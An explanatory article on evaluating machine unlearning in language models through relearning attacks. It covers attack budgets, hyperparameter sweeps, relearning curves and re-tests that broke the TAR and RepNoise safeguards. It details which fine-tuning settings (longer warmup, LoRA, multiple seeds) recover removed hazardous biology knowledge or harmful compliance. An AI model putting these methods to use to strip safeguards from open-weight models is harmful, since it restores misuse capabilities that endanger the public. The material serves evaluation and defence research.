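# Measuring recovery of unlearned knowledge: attack budgets, hyperparameter sweeps and relearning curves

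## What a recovery experiment must specify

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge may be private data, a copyrighted book, or technical material that could help someone build a weapon. These methods usually use two datasets, a forget set containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing material on which the model should perform as well as before.

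A recovery experiment tests whether the removal of knowledge from a model lasts. The tester trains the unlearned model a little more on a chosen body of text, a form of fine-tuning called a relearning attack, and then measures how much of the removed knowledge has come back. If the tester chooses the attack's settings poorly, the removal can look secure even when the knowledge is easy to recover.

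### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A model that fails every question on the forget set may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped putting it in its answers. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used image classifiers to illustrate this problem. If a network that recognises handwritten digits has its output for the digit 9 deleted, it gets every picture of a 9 wrong, although its earlier layers still hold everything it learned about the shape of a 9. In their experiments, this deletion produced 100% error on a forgotten class, as did retraining a network from scratch without that class, which is the result a perfect method should match. But networks treated with the baseline methods regained perfect performance on the forgotten pictures after a little more training.

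A model that never saw the forgotten examples may still classify most of them correctly, so the lowest possible score is not always the right target. When Golatkar and colleagues set out to forget 100 pictures from a class and keep the rest, the network retrained without those pictures misclassified only 15.3% of them in a set of celebrity faces, and 19.3% in the standard image set CIFAR-10. It had learned to recognise the class from the other pictures. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) therefore compares accuracy on the forget set with that of a retrained model, and warns against blindly minimising forget-set accuracy.

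*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. Let Y be the true answer to a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This means that if the organization had been founded in the other year, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a large model, so a relearning attack serves as an indirect test.

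Even perfect outputs would not show that a model's knowledge has been removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further until its outputs matched those of a model that had seen only English. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster.

### The experiment in order

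The tester first applies an unlearning method to an original model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly downloadable language model. The methods were meant to remove biology knowledge that could be misused.

The experiment must also specify the relearning set, the data on which the attacker fine-tunes. It may overlap with the forget set or avoid it. Che and colleagues used biology papers from the forget set in some runs, biology papers from the retain set in others, and Wikipedia text in a third group. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a random tenth of the forget set, which is 1% of the full dataset.

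After the fine-tuning, the tester tests the model on the removed knowledge. Che and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) built it from four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing earns about 25%. One version of the paper counts 4,157 questions, while the proceedings version gives the more usual figure of 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and leave out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it has learned into a working sequence of steps.

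The original Llama model scored 0.70 on the biology questions. RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text, lowered the score to 0.26, almost exactly chance. The strongest attack on the model's weights or internal activity raised it to 0.57.

Small test sets also add noise. Deeb and Roger scored two runs on 157 questions each and estimated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. That margin accounts for the random choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

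The last step is to compare the attacked model with a reference model. One of the two common choices is the original model after the same attack. Deeb and Roger divide the attacked unlearned model's accuracy by the attacked original's and call the result the recovery rate. If the two score 63% and 70%, the recovery rate is 0.90. On a four-option test, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, so its recovery rate would be 0.36 rather than zero.

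The other choice is a never-taught model, also called an oracle or a filtered model, which is trained without the knowledge in question. Its performance under the same attack shows how much a model can learn from the relearning set alone. Producing one requires repeating the original training on cleaned data, which is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

### The settings of one attack

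Fine-tuning is a loop. At each step the program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the model's predictions are. It works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and shifts the weights a little in that direction. One pass through the whole relearning set is an epoch. The length of the attack follows:

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

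An attack with 64 examples, 2 epochs and a batch size of 8 takes 64 × 2 / 8 = 16 steps. Che and colleagues ran attacks of this size. Their examples had at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model processed at most 65,536 tokens in the whole attack. The formula can also be used to check published settings. For another of their attacks, Che and colleagues list 400 examples, 2 epochs, a batch size of 16 and 25 steps. The first three figures give 50 steps, so one of the entries is presumably wrong. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing attacks that use relearning sets of different sizes, because at a batch size of 8, one epoch is 8 steps on 64 examples and 800 steps on 6,400.

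The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. In the simplest form of training, the new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Most runs also follow a schedule, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its full value during warmup and falls again during decay. The schedule can matter a great deal in a short attack. For example, a 16-step attack with a 100-step linear warmup ends at 16% of the learning rate that the tester reports.

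The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient unchanged, AdamW rescales each weight's change based on its recent gradients, and Lion keeps only the direction of each weight's change, not its size. A learning rate therefore means little unless the optimizer is also named. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites Deeb and Roger among the sources for a usual learning rate range of 1e-5 to 5e-5 (1e-5 is 0.00001). But Deeb and Roger's standard runs used Lion with six learning rates from 1e-7 to 3.2e-6, all below that range.

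The attacker also decides which weights may change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights, trains pairs of small matrices, and adds their products to the originals. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million entries, while LoRA of rank 16 trains two matrices of 65,536 entries each, together about 0.8% as many. The two methods need different learning rates. In their 16-step attacks, Che and colleagues used 2e-5 for full fine-tuning and 1e-4 for LoRA.

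Finally, the experiment must specify the random seed, the starting number for the program's random choices, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different scores.

These settings and the relearning set make up the attacker configuration. The attack budget limits how many steps, distinct examples, tokens and tries the attacker may use, and how much computing power. It includes tries because a tester who reports the best of many attempts has run a stronger attack than one who makes a single attempt. The *TRIAGE* paper gives a compact example of a configuration: AdamW with a learning rate of 1e-5, 50 documents, 5 epochs, batch size 4, warmup over the first 3% of steps followed by linear decay, LoRA of rank 16, and a cap of 500 steps. If each document is one example, the formula gives about 63 steps,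 far below the cap.

### Why the learning rate has a useful middle

A poorly chosen learning rate can make unlearning look successful when it isn't. If the rate is very low, the weights hardly change and the attack recovers nothing. If it is very high, the attack damages the model so badly that it fails on everything, including the forgotten material.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented people. They repeated the attack at five learning rates (a learning-rate sweep), keeping the data, the optimizer (AdamW) and the length (one epoch) fixed. In each cell below, the first number is extraction strength, which is high when the model can produce the rest of a forgotten answer from its first few words. The second is utility, a score for performance on what the model should have kept. NPO, another unlearning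 method, trains the model to disprefer the forgotten answers.

| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.035 / 0.581 | 0.085 / 0.568 | 0.060 / 0.593 |
| 5e-6 | 0.047 / 0.584 | 0.104 / 0.565 | 0.062 / 0.590 |
| 1e-5 | 0.461 / 0.587 | 0.137 / 0.576 | 0.068 / 0.588 |
| 2e-5 | 0.611 / 0.592 | 0.259 / 0.590 | 0.103 / 0.582 |
| 5e-5 | 0.358 / 0.550 | 0.270 / 0.550 | 0.135 / 0.541 |
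| 1e-4 | 0.134 / 0.445 | 0.134 / 0.442 | 0.109 / 0.446 |

Doubling the value from 5e-6 to 1e-5 takes the RMU model from almost no recovery to a great deal. At 1e-4 its extraction strength is low again, but utility has dropped by about a quarter, so the low score mostly reflects damage to the model. A reader who didn't see utility, the second number in each cell, could mistake that damage for robustness.

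In Chen and colleagues' results, the ranking of the models also changes with the learning rate. At 5e-6 the RMU model recovers less than the NPO model, but at 1e-5 it recovers more than three times as much. This is a problem for evaluations at a single setting. *TRIAGE* does not vary the strength of its attack and limits its claim to the order of the models at one fixed budget, but even that order could change with the learning rate.

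Chen and colleagues exclude any setting at which no unlearned model's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, because they don't count it as a real attack. The rule is sensible here because the RMU model is known to be vulnerable, so its response shows whether the attack works. If every model in a comparison were truly robust, the same rule would exclude the evidence of their robustness.

They also tried five optimizers at a learning rate of 1e-4. Plain SGD left the RMU model at its starting value of 0.035, while Adagrad, which also adapts its step for each weight, raised it to 0.597 with utility intact. They conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. The test does not fully support that, because all five optimizers ran at the same learning rate and SGD commonly needs a much larger one than AdamW.

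### The relearning curve

A relearning curve plots performance on the removed knowledge against the amount of fine-tuning. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of four-option questions about a fictional island, and a developer then makes it unlearn what it knows about the island. The attacker fine-tunes it on text that contains the answers, and a model that was never taught about the island goes through the same attack. The scores below are invented.

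| Steps | Unlearned model | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 48% | 26% |
| 50 | 71% | 33% |
| 200 | 78% | 69% |

Before the attack, the two models score about the same. After 50 steps they are 38 points apart, which is good evidence that the unlearned model had kept some knowledge of the island. By step 200 the gap has shrunk to 9 points, because both models have learned about the island from the attack. Measuring only at the start and the end would miss most of the difference.

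Real curves can show the same late rise. When Chen and colleagues ran their attack at 1e-5 for ten epochs, extraction strength reached 0.999 in the RMU model and rose from 0.060 to 0.365 in the never-taught model. *Learning with Unlearning* uses a shorter version of the test, running five epochs on the forget set and comparing with a retrained model after each one.

Relearning time is the oldest summary of a relearning curve. Golatkar and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2019 as the number of epochs a network needs before its loss on the forgotten data falls to a fixed threshold, and compared the result with that of a retrained network. A follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), set the threshold at the original model's loss and described relearning time as a proxy for the information left in the weights. Later work also uses the area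 under or between curves, and the worst-case curve, which plots the highest recovery that any tested configuration achieved at each point of the budget.

### Three questions for one experiment

To test whether the information is still in the weights, the tester should make the attack as strong as possible, with many steps and a wide search over settings. The relearning set must not give away the test answers, or the attack may reteach the model information it had lost. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure because, without a reliable baseline, the number of steps cannot show whether the information was hidden or gone. Success under these conditions is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights. Failure is weaker evidence that it was gone, since a better attack might have recovered it.

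*How large an attack budget does it take to restore a useful capability?* Here the experiment measures the budget, and the attacker may train on the forget set itself. The attacker has no reason to care whether fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or taught it anew, but the developer does. If a model that was never taught the material learns it on an equally small budget, better unlearning would not have increased the budget the attacker needed.

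An experiment can test whether ordinary fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back by accident. For example, some of the forgotten content may return when a company adapts an unlearned model to its own work, using data unrelated to the removal request. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies this case. The right settings for this test are the ones ordinary users choose, because searching for the most damaging learning rate would overstate how often such accidents happen.

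The answers can differ for a single model. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model from the table above on retain data alone, at a learning rate of 1e-5, its extraction strength stayed at 0.039. Adding the forget set to the same attack raised it to 0.461. Another RMU model in the same paper rose from 0.056 to 0.291 on retain data alone, so the first model's resistance to that attack does not extend to RMU in general.

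## TAR and RepNoise: durability claims and their re-testing

In 2024 two research teams published RepNoise and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. Both are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the developer can't intervene once an attack has begun. RepNoise is meant to stop fine-tuning from making a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and TAR is meant to keep unlearned knowledge from returning. Both teams reported strong resistance, but a third team later repeated the two teams' attacks with small changes and broke both safeguards.

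### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only routes around them. When a language model reads a text, each layer turns it into a set of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. If the activations for a harmful request still carry the information needed to answer it, a short attack can put that information back to use. RepNoise training tries to strip it out by minimising a loss with three parts:

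L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and training keeps it low so that the model stays useful. L_harmful is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and training raises it because the term is subtracted. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training lowers it layer by layer. This term is included because a model can predict harmful answers badly while its earlier layers still represent the request in full. The constants α and β set how much each part counts.

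The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates, and a classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks. A version trained without the noise term reached 0.77 at the highest learning rate, so most of the protection came from the noise term. Freezing the early layers during RepNoise training also weakened the defense, and even the mildest attack then raised the score to 0.73.

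The RepNoise paper reports that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the method, as can a relearning set drawn from a different collection of harmful questions. A footnote adds that a thorough search over attack settings can succeed, so nobody should treat RepNoise as a comprehensive defence.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR in two stages. The first, an unlearning step called Random Mapping, assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text point in the same directions as those vectors. It also trains the model normally on the retain set to preserve its other capabilities. Random Mapping alone lowered the WMDP biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 59.4% on average.

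The second stage uses meta-learning, a kind of training that takes into account what later training will do to the model. Researchers normally use it to produce a model that learns new tasks quickly. TAR uses it to produce one that learns the forbidden material badly. Each of its 750 rounds goes like this:

1. Run a simulated relearning attack of 64 steps on the current model.
2. At several points along the attack, measure the attacked model's entropy on forget text that the attack did not use. Entropy is high when the model has no idea which token comes next.
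3. Work out which weight changes would raise that entropy, and apply them to the model as it was before the attack.
4. In the same update, train on the retain set, and keep the activations there close to what they were.

The third step uses an approximation, because tracing exactly how each weight influences all 64 steps of the attack would take too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift Δ, so that θ′ = θ + Δ, where θ is the model before the attack and θ′ is the model after it. The method assumes that a small change in θ does not change Δ, so it applies to θ the same update that would make θ′ worse at the forbidden material.

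Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy as the target after trying to maximise the attacker's loss directly. In that attempt, the loss exploded in the first few steps but stayed low later on. With entropy, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

According to the original abstract, attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The team tested 28 attacker configurations ("adversaries"), with attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Average biology accuracy after these attacks was 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for RMU. The averages for chemistry and cybersecurity, from 24 configurations each, were 27.6% and 29.5%.

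The biology average covers 28 attacks, of which only two ran for 5,000 steps; the rest ran for 1,000. Twenty of the 28 used the same relearning set. Four used the optimizers SGD or Adadelta at learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5, which are very low for either. (In Chen and colleagues' optimizer test, plain SGD recovered nothing even at 1e-4.) Two used LoRA, and both broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues reported both LoRA results in their analysis section and suggested that future work could easily fix the weakness. But the abstract does not mention it, and two successful attacks barely change an average over 28. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two raised it to 65%, the mean would be 30.6%.

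### The same attacks with different seeds

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, released in December 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used the models the original teams had released and consulted both teams about the work.

The original RepNoise code always fed the relearning set to the model in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result every time. As a first, small change, Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the original team had reported its results correctly, but it had tested only one ordering of the data, in which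 the attack failed.

The TAR code included a shuffling step, but a library function that ran afterwards could put the data back in a fixed order or override the chosen seed. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the data beforehand. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology, which is chance. The table shows the results after 1,000 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of 2e-5.

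| Attack | Relearning set | Schedule | Batch size | Weights trained | Published result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | Forget | Constant | 32 | All | Near chance | Best of five above 60% |
| Original 2 | Forget | Constant | 64 | All | About 45% | Best of five above 60% |
| Original 3 | Forget | 30-step warmup, then constant | 64 | All | Near chance | Best of five above 60% |
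| Original 4 | Forget | Constant | 64 | LoRA | Largely recovered | Largely recovered |
| New 1 | Forget | 100-step warmup, then decay | 64 | All | Not tested | Largely recovered, with little variation |
| New 2 | Retain | 100-step warmup, then decay | 64 | All | Not tested | Largely recovered |

The first two attacks differ only in batch size. If the seed alone can move the score from near chance to above 60%, one run of each isn't enough to tell whether a batch of 64 makes a stronger attack than a batch of 32, even if the published results seem to show that it does.

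The test questions are very unlikely to be responsible for the variation. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for a model at chance. The differences between seeds are about thirty times larger.

Tamirisa and colleagues address much of this in a later version of the TAR paper. They explain the seed bug and the variability of 1,000-step attacks, and now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. They test 26 attacker configurations and average their 500-step attacks over three seeds. In this version, the biology average is 28.1% before attack and 35.2% after.

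### The maximum, the mean and the spread

If a single run of an attack has a 40% chance of success, a tester who runs it once has a 60% chance of seeing the safeguard hold. Five independent runs all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

Several failed runs don't show that an attack rarely succeeds. If all five runs fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Ruling out a success rate above 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

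A claim about security should therefore be based on the highest recovery across seeds, because the attacker chooses the seeds and can keep the best model. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for this reason. The attacker must recognise which run worked, but the loss gives a strong hint. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when the loss falls far enough, WMDP accuracy often recovers too.

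A maximum across runs never falls as the tester adds runs, so a safeguard tested with 20 seeds will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested with three. Comparisons therefore need the same number of runs for each safeguard. Extra runs also require more computing. At a given batch size, five runs of 1,000 steps take about as much computing as one run of 5,000 steps, the longest attack in the original TAR paper.

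The mean is more useful for accidents, where an ordinary user fine-tunes the model once and doesn't look for the worst seed. It also reduces the effect of luck when a tester compares two methods. But it can misrepresent the individual runs. If three runs end at 25% and two at 65%, the mean is 41%, a score no run produced. The three-seed averages in the revised TAR paper have the same problem, since one successful attack and two failures could still give a fairly low average.

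When results vary this much, it's best to publish every score, so readers can see whether an attack always recovers a little or sometimes recovers nearly everything. The second pattern suggests that something specific is making some runs fail, and an attacker could find and fix it.

### Changing the trainer, the schedule and the trained weights

Qi and colleagues next replaced the two original teams' custom trainers, the programs that run the fine-tuning loop, with a standard one from Hugging Face. The attacks generally became more reliable, and the RepNoise model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

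One likely reason is a mistake in the RepNoise attack code, which computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding (filler that brings short examples up to a common length). Part of each update therefore went into predicting padding. The new code computed the loss only on the answers. It also sampled the model's answers at random during testing, whereas the old code always took the most likely token, so the two setups differed in testing as well as training.

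The RepNoise test data shared 75.3% of its examples with the attack data, so memorisation could have made an attack look stronger than it was. Qi and colleagues built separate attack and test sets and still found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

The learning-rate schedule made a large difference to attacks on TAR. New 1 in the table is Original 3 with 100 warmup steps instead of 30 and a learning rate that then decays towards zero instead of staying constant. Original 3 gave widely varying results and sometimes failed, while New 1 recovered most of the lost accuracy every time with almost exactly the same amount of compute.

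Qi and colleagues confirmed the TAR team's own result for LoRA and argued that it should count as a failure of the safeguard, since attackers are likely to use LoRA. The two LoRA attacks in the TAR paper were not even well tuned. They used learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5, while Che and colleagues used 1e-4 in their short LoRA attacks.

All six kinds of simulated biology attack in TAR's training used full fine-tuning with AdamW and no warmup, so the safeguard never trained against its weak points, longer warmup and LoRA. Another result in the TAR paper fits this pattern. An attack that combined a phase on the retain set with a phase on the forget set raised biology accuracy to 63.9% on an earlier version of the method. After Tamirisa and colleagues added that kind of attack to the training, accuracy on the same test was 24.7%. This shows, as they argue, that developers can patch specific weaknesses,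 but it also suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer thought to simulate.

### Why some attacks on TAR failed

To understand how TAR worked, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size during attacks. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradient was extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these early updates changed the weights so much that the model broke and never recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen the same early explosion when choosing a loss for TAR, and had tried to prevent it.

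Warmup helps because it keeps the first updates small. At step 10, the learning rate is 2e-5 with no warmup, about 6.7e-6 with a 30-step warmup, and 2e-6 with a 100-step warmup. In the attack with the long warmup, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to zero.

The size of the gradient may not be the whole explanation. AdamW rescales its updates, so a gradient a thousand times larger does not move the weights a thousand times further. More likely, TAR leaves the model at a point where the loss changes very sharply in some directions, so gradients are huge and even normal-sized steps overshoot. Smaller first steps would avoid the problem in either case.

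A model that lacks some knowledge should still be able to learn it from suitable text, perhaps slowly, but without its loss exploding. If an attack fails because training becomes unstable, the failure shows that the model is hard to train from that starting point, but not that the knowledge is gone.

A result that Tamirisa and colleagues offered as evidence of TAR's strength supports the same conclusion. In one of their 1,000-step attacks, the loss on biology text never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. Someone who knew English but no biology could predict the text of a biology paper much better than that. So the attack had left the model unable to predict ordinary text, and a test of general ability afterward would have revealed the damage.

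### Whether the knowledge was still there

Recovery after training on the forget set does not prove that the model had kept the knowledge, since the attacker might be teaching it something new. Qi and colleagues therefore also ran the attack listed as New 2, which uses only the retain set. They reasoned that if a model had truly lost some knowledge, training on data that lacks it should not restore it. WMDP biology accuracy still largely recovered under this attack.

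This is good evidence, but some relevant biology could have ended up in the retain set. Tamirisa and colleagues separated the two sets by having a language model label passages as cellular biology or not. Running the same attack on a version of Llama-3-8B that was never taught this knowledge would show how much of it a model learns from the retain set, but neither team had such a model.

More direct evidence comes from the first TAR model the team released, which could answer many WMDP questions without any fine-tuning. The standard test did not detect this. It checks which of the letters A to D gets the highest score as the next token, and the model's accuracy was 24.0%. When Qi and colleagues added only the marker that normally opens a text for Llama 3, accuracy rose to 39.8%. They also put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, let the model write a full reply, and had GPT-4o or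 a person work out which option it had chosen. Accuracy was then above 45%.

RepNoise did no better under a similar check. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand attacks of this type, and the re-test's 25 passes over the data may partly explain the disagreement. The literature still tends to describe the method as removal. A May 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, discusses RepNoise under the heading of eliminating harmful representations. RepNoise was designed to do this, but the re-test gives little reason to believe that it succeeds.

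### What TAR cost the model

After the prompt problem was discovered, the TAR team independently released a second model. Biology-related text had contaminated the first model's retain set, so training had protected some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. With that text removed, accuracy stayed between 24% and 28% however Qi and colleagues formatted the prompt. All the attacks in the table above were run on this second model.

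The second TAR model was worse at ordinary biology, however. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the model often replied with gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, a score computed with another language model that is higher for text less like normal writing. The average was 3.8 for the original Llama's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's.

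The damage went well beyond biology. All the scores below are percentages.

| Test | Original Llama | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

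These figures are biased in TAR's favor, because Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats for each test and kept the better result. The last row is the oddest, because there TAR, a safeguard against misuse, made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training weakened its tendency to refuse.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the loss of general ability using MMLU and called the trade-off modest. But a model can do reasonably well on MMLU without being able to write a sentence, because testers score it like WMDP, by comparing the four answer letters. Mathematics and programming tests require the model to write a coherent answer.

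The losses also make the results of the retain-set attack harder to interpret. If TAR had damaged the model's general knowledge of biology, some of the rise in WMDP accuracy may have come from repairing that damage, though this would make no difference to an attacker, since the model answers the questions either way.

### The value of slowing an attacker down

A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, and buyers know this. The original claims for TAR specified the length of the attack in steps, but were much less clear about which tools the attacker could use.

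Both defending teams acknowledged limits. The RepNoise paper warned about high learning rates from the start, and Qi and colleagues mostly tested the method at rates where it was supposed to work. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that TAR increases the initial effort an attack takes, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other protections.

TAR may also keep harmless fine-tuning from accidentally restoring unlearned knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology version on economics texts for 800 steps. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP biology accuracy stayed at 24.0%. The learning rate was 2e-6, a tenth of the one used in the re-test's attacks, so more aggressive training might give a different result.

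How much the safeguard slows a deliberate attacker depends on what the attacker knows. Someone whose runs each succeed with probability 0.4 will need 2.5 runs on average, which is a small obstacle when an attack takes a few hours on rented hardware. Someone who knows to use a longer warmup, or to switch to LoRA, avoids even that delay. Qi and colleagues found that a longer warmup helps by studying how TAR worked. They acknowledge that no one can try every possible configuration by hand, and later evaluations address this problem by automating the search.

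## One attack setting or a search over many: evaluations from 2026

Three papers from 2026 choose attack settings differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from September, runs the same attack on every unlearned model. Chen and colleagues, in an August paper, change the settings of their attack one at a time. *TamperBench*, a toolkit by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD, automatically searches through 40 configurations for each pairing of a model and an attack.

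### One attack for every model

*TRIAGE* uses the small LoRA attack described earlier, about 63 steps on 50 forget-set documents. It measures the gain, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy after unlearning, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP. It argues that the attack should be small so that recovery reflects how easily the knowledge returns rather than how much compute the attacker used. It acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so it claims only to rank the models.

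The table shows results for six of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.0% before unlearning. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. DPO is another method based on preferences between answers. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict forget-set text badly.

| Method | After unlearning | After attack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 |
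| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 |
| SimNPO | 38.8% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.0 |

The attack brought each of the first five models back to within a point of the original score. The gain therefore mostly measures how much accuracy unlearning removed, and DPO has the smallest gain of the five because it removed the least. A stronger attack could hardly recover more from these models. A weaker one might have ranked them differently, since some may have recovered within ten steps and others only near the end.

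A gain near zero is also hard to interpret because it can have opposite causes. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model, whose accuracy on general questions fell from 65.7% to 26.8%, and the attack did not repair the damage. Another method, ATU, gained only 0.3 points because its model still scored 57.0% after unlearning, so there was nothing to recover.

Even a model that unlearning has made unusable can recover. On Zephyr-7B, another open model, the same attack restored 16.5 of the 30 points that gradient ascent had removed. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent reduced a small Llama model's utility to zero. One epoch of training on the retain set raised its utility to 0.596, a normal level for that model, and its extraction strength from 0.033 to 0.392. Gradient ascent has the best score in the table above, but a different relearning set might well have reversed the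 unlearning.

### Changing one setting at a time

Besides the learning-rate sweep described earlier, Chen and colleagues varied the optimizer, the relearning set and the length of the attack. They included their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which zeroes a small share of the weights that matter for the forget set but little for the retain set.

Their results show that the order of two methods can reverse when the learning rate changes. At a learning rate of 1e-5, extraction strength rose by 0.052 in the NPO model and 0.058 in the FRP model. At 2e-5, it rose by 0.174 and 0.116, respectively. Both rates count as real attacks under Chen and colleagues' 0.10 rule. The gap at 1e-5 is only 0.006 and comes from a single seed, so it is closer to a tie than a win for NPO. But a tester who used only 1e-5 would have missed the clear difference at 2e-5.

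The choice of relearning set affects the ranking of the methods far more. The next table gives extraction strength for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with every attack running for one epoch at a learning rate of 1e-5. Selective pruning is an older pruning method.

| Model | Before attack | Retain set only | Forget set only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |
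| NPO | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.204 | 0.396 |
| Selective pruning | 0.217 | 0.341 | 0.456 | 0.507 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.098 | 0.581 |
| Never taught | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

After either single-set attack, the RMU model is about as hard to extract answers from as a model that never saw them. After the combined attack, it is the worst in the table. Part of the difference between the last two columns may come from the length of the attack, because one epoch on both sets has ten times as many steps as one epoch on the forget set alone. But the retain-only attack is nearly as long as the combined one, so length can't explain the jump from 0.058 to 0.810. The ranking that *TRIAGE* reports therefore depends on its relearning set as well as its budget.

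A learning rate was also too low in 2025 work on unlearning with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. An attack at 1e-6 recovered almost nothing, unlike one at 1e-5.

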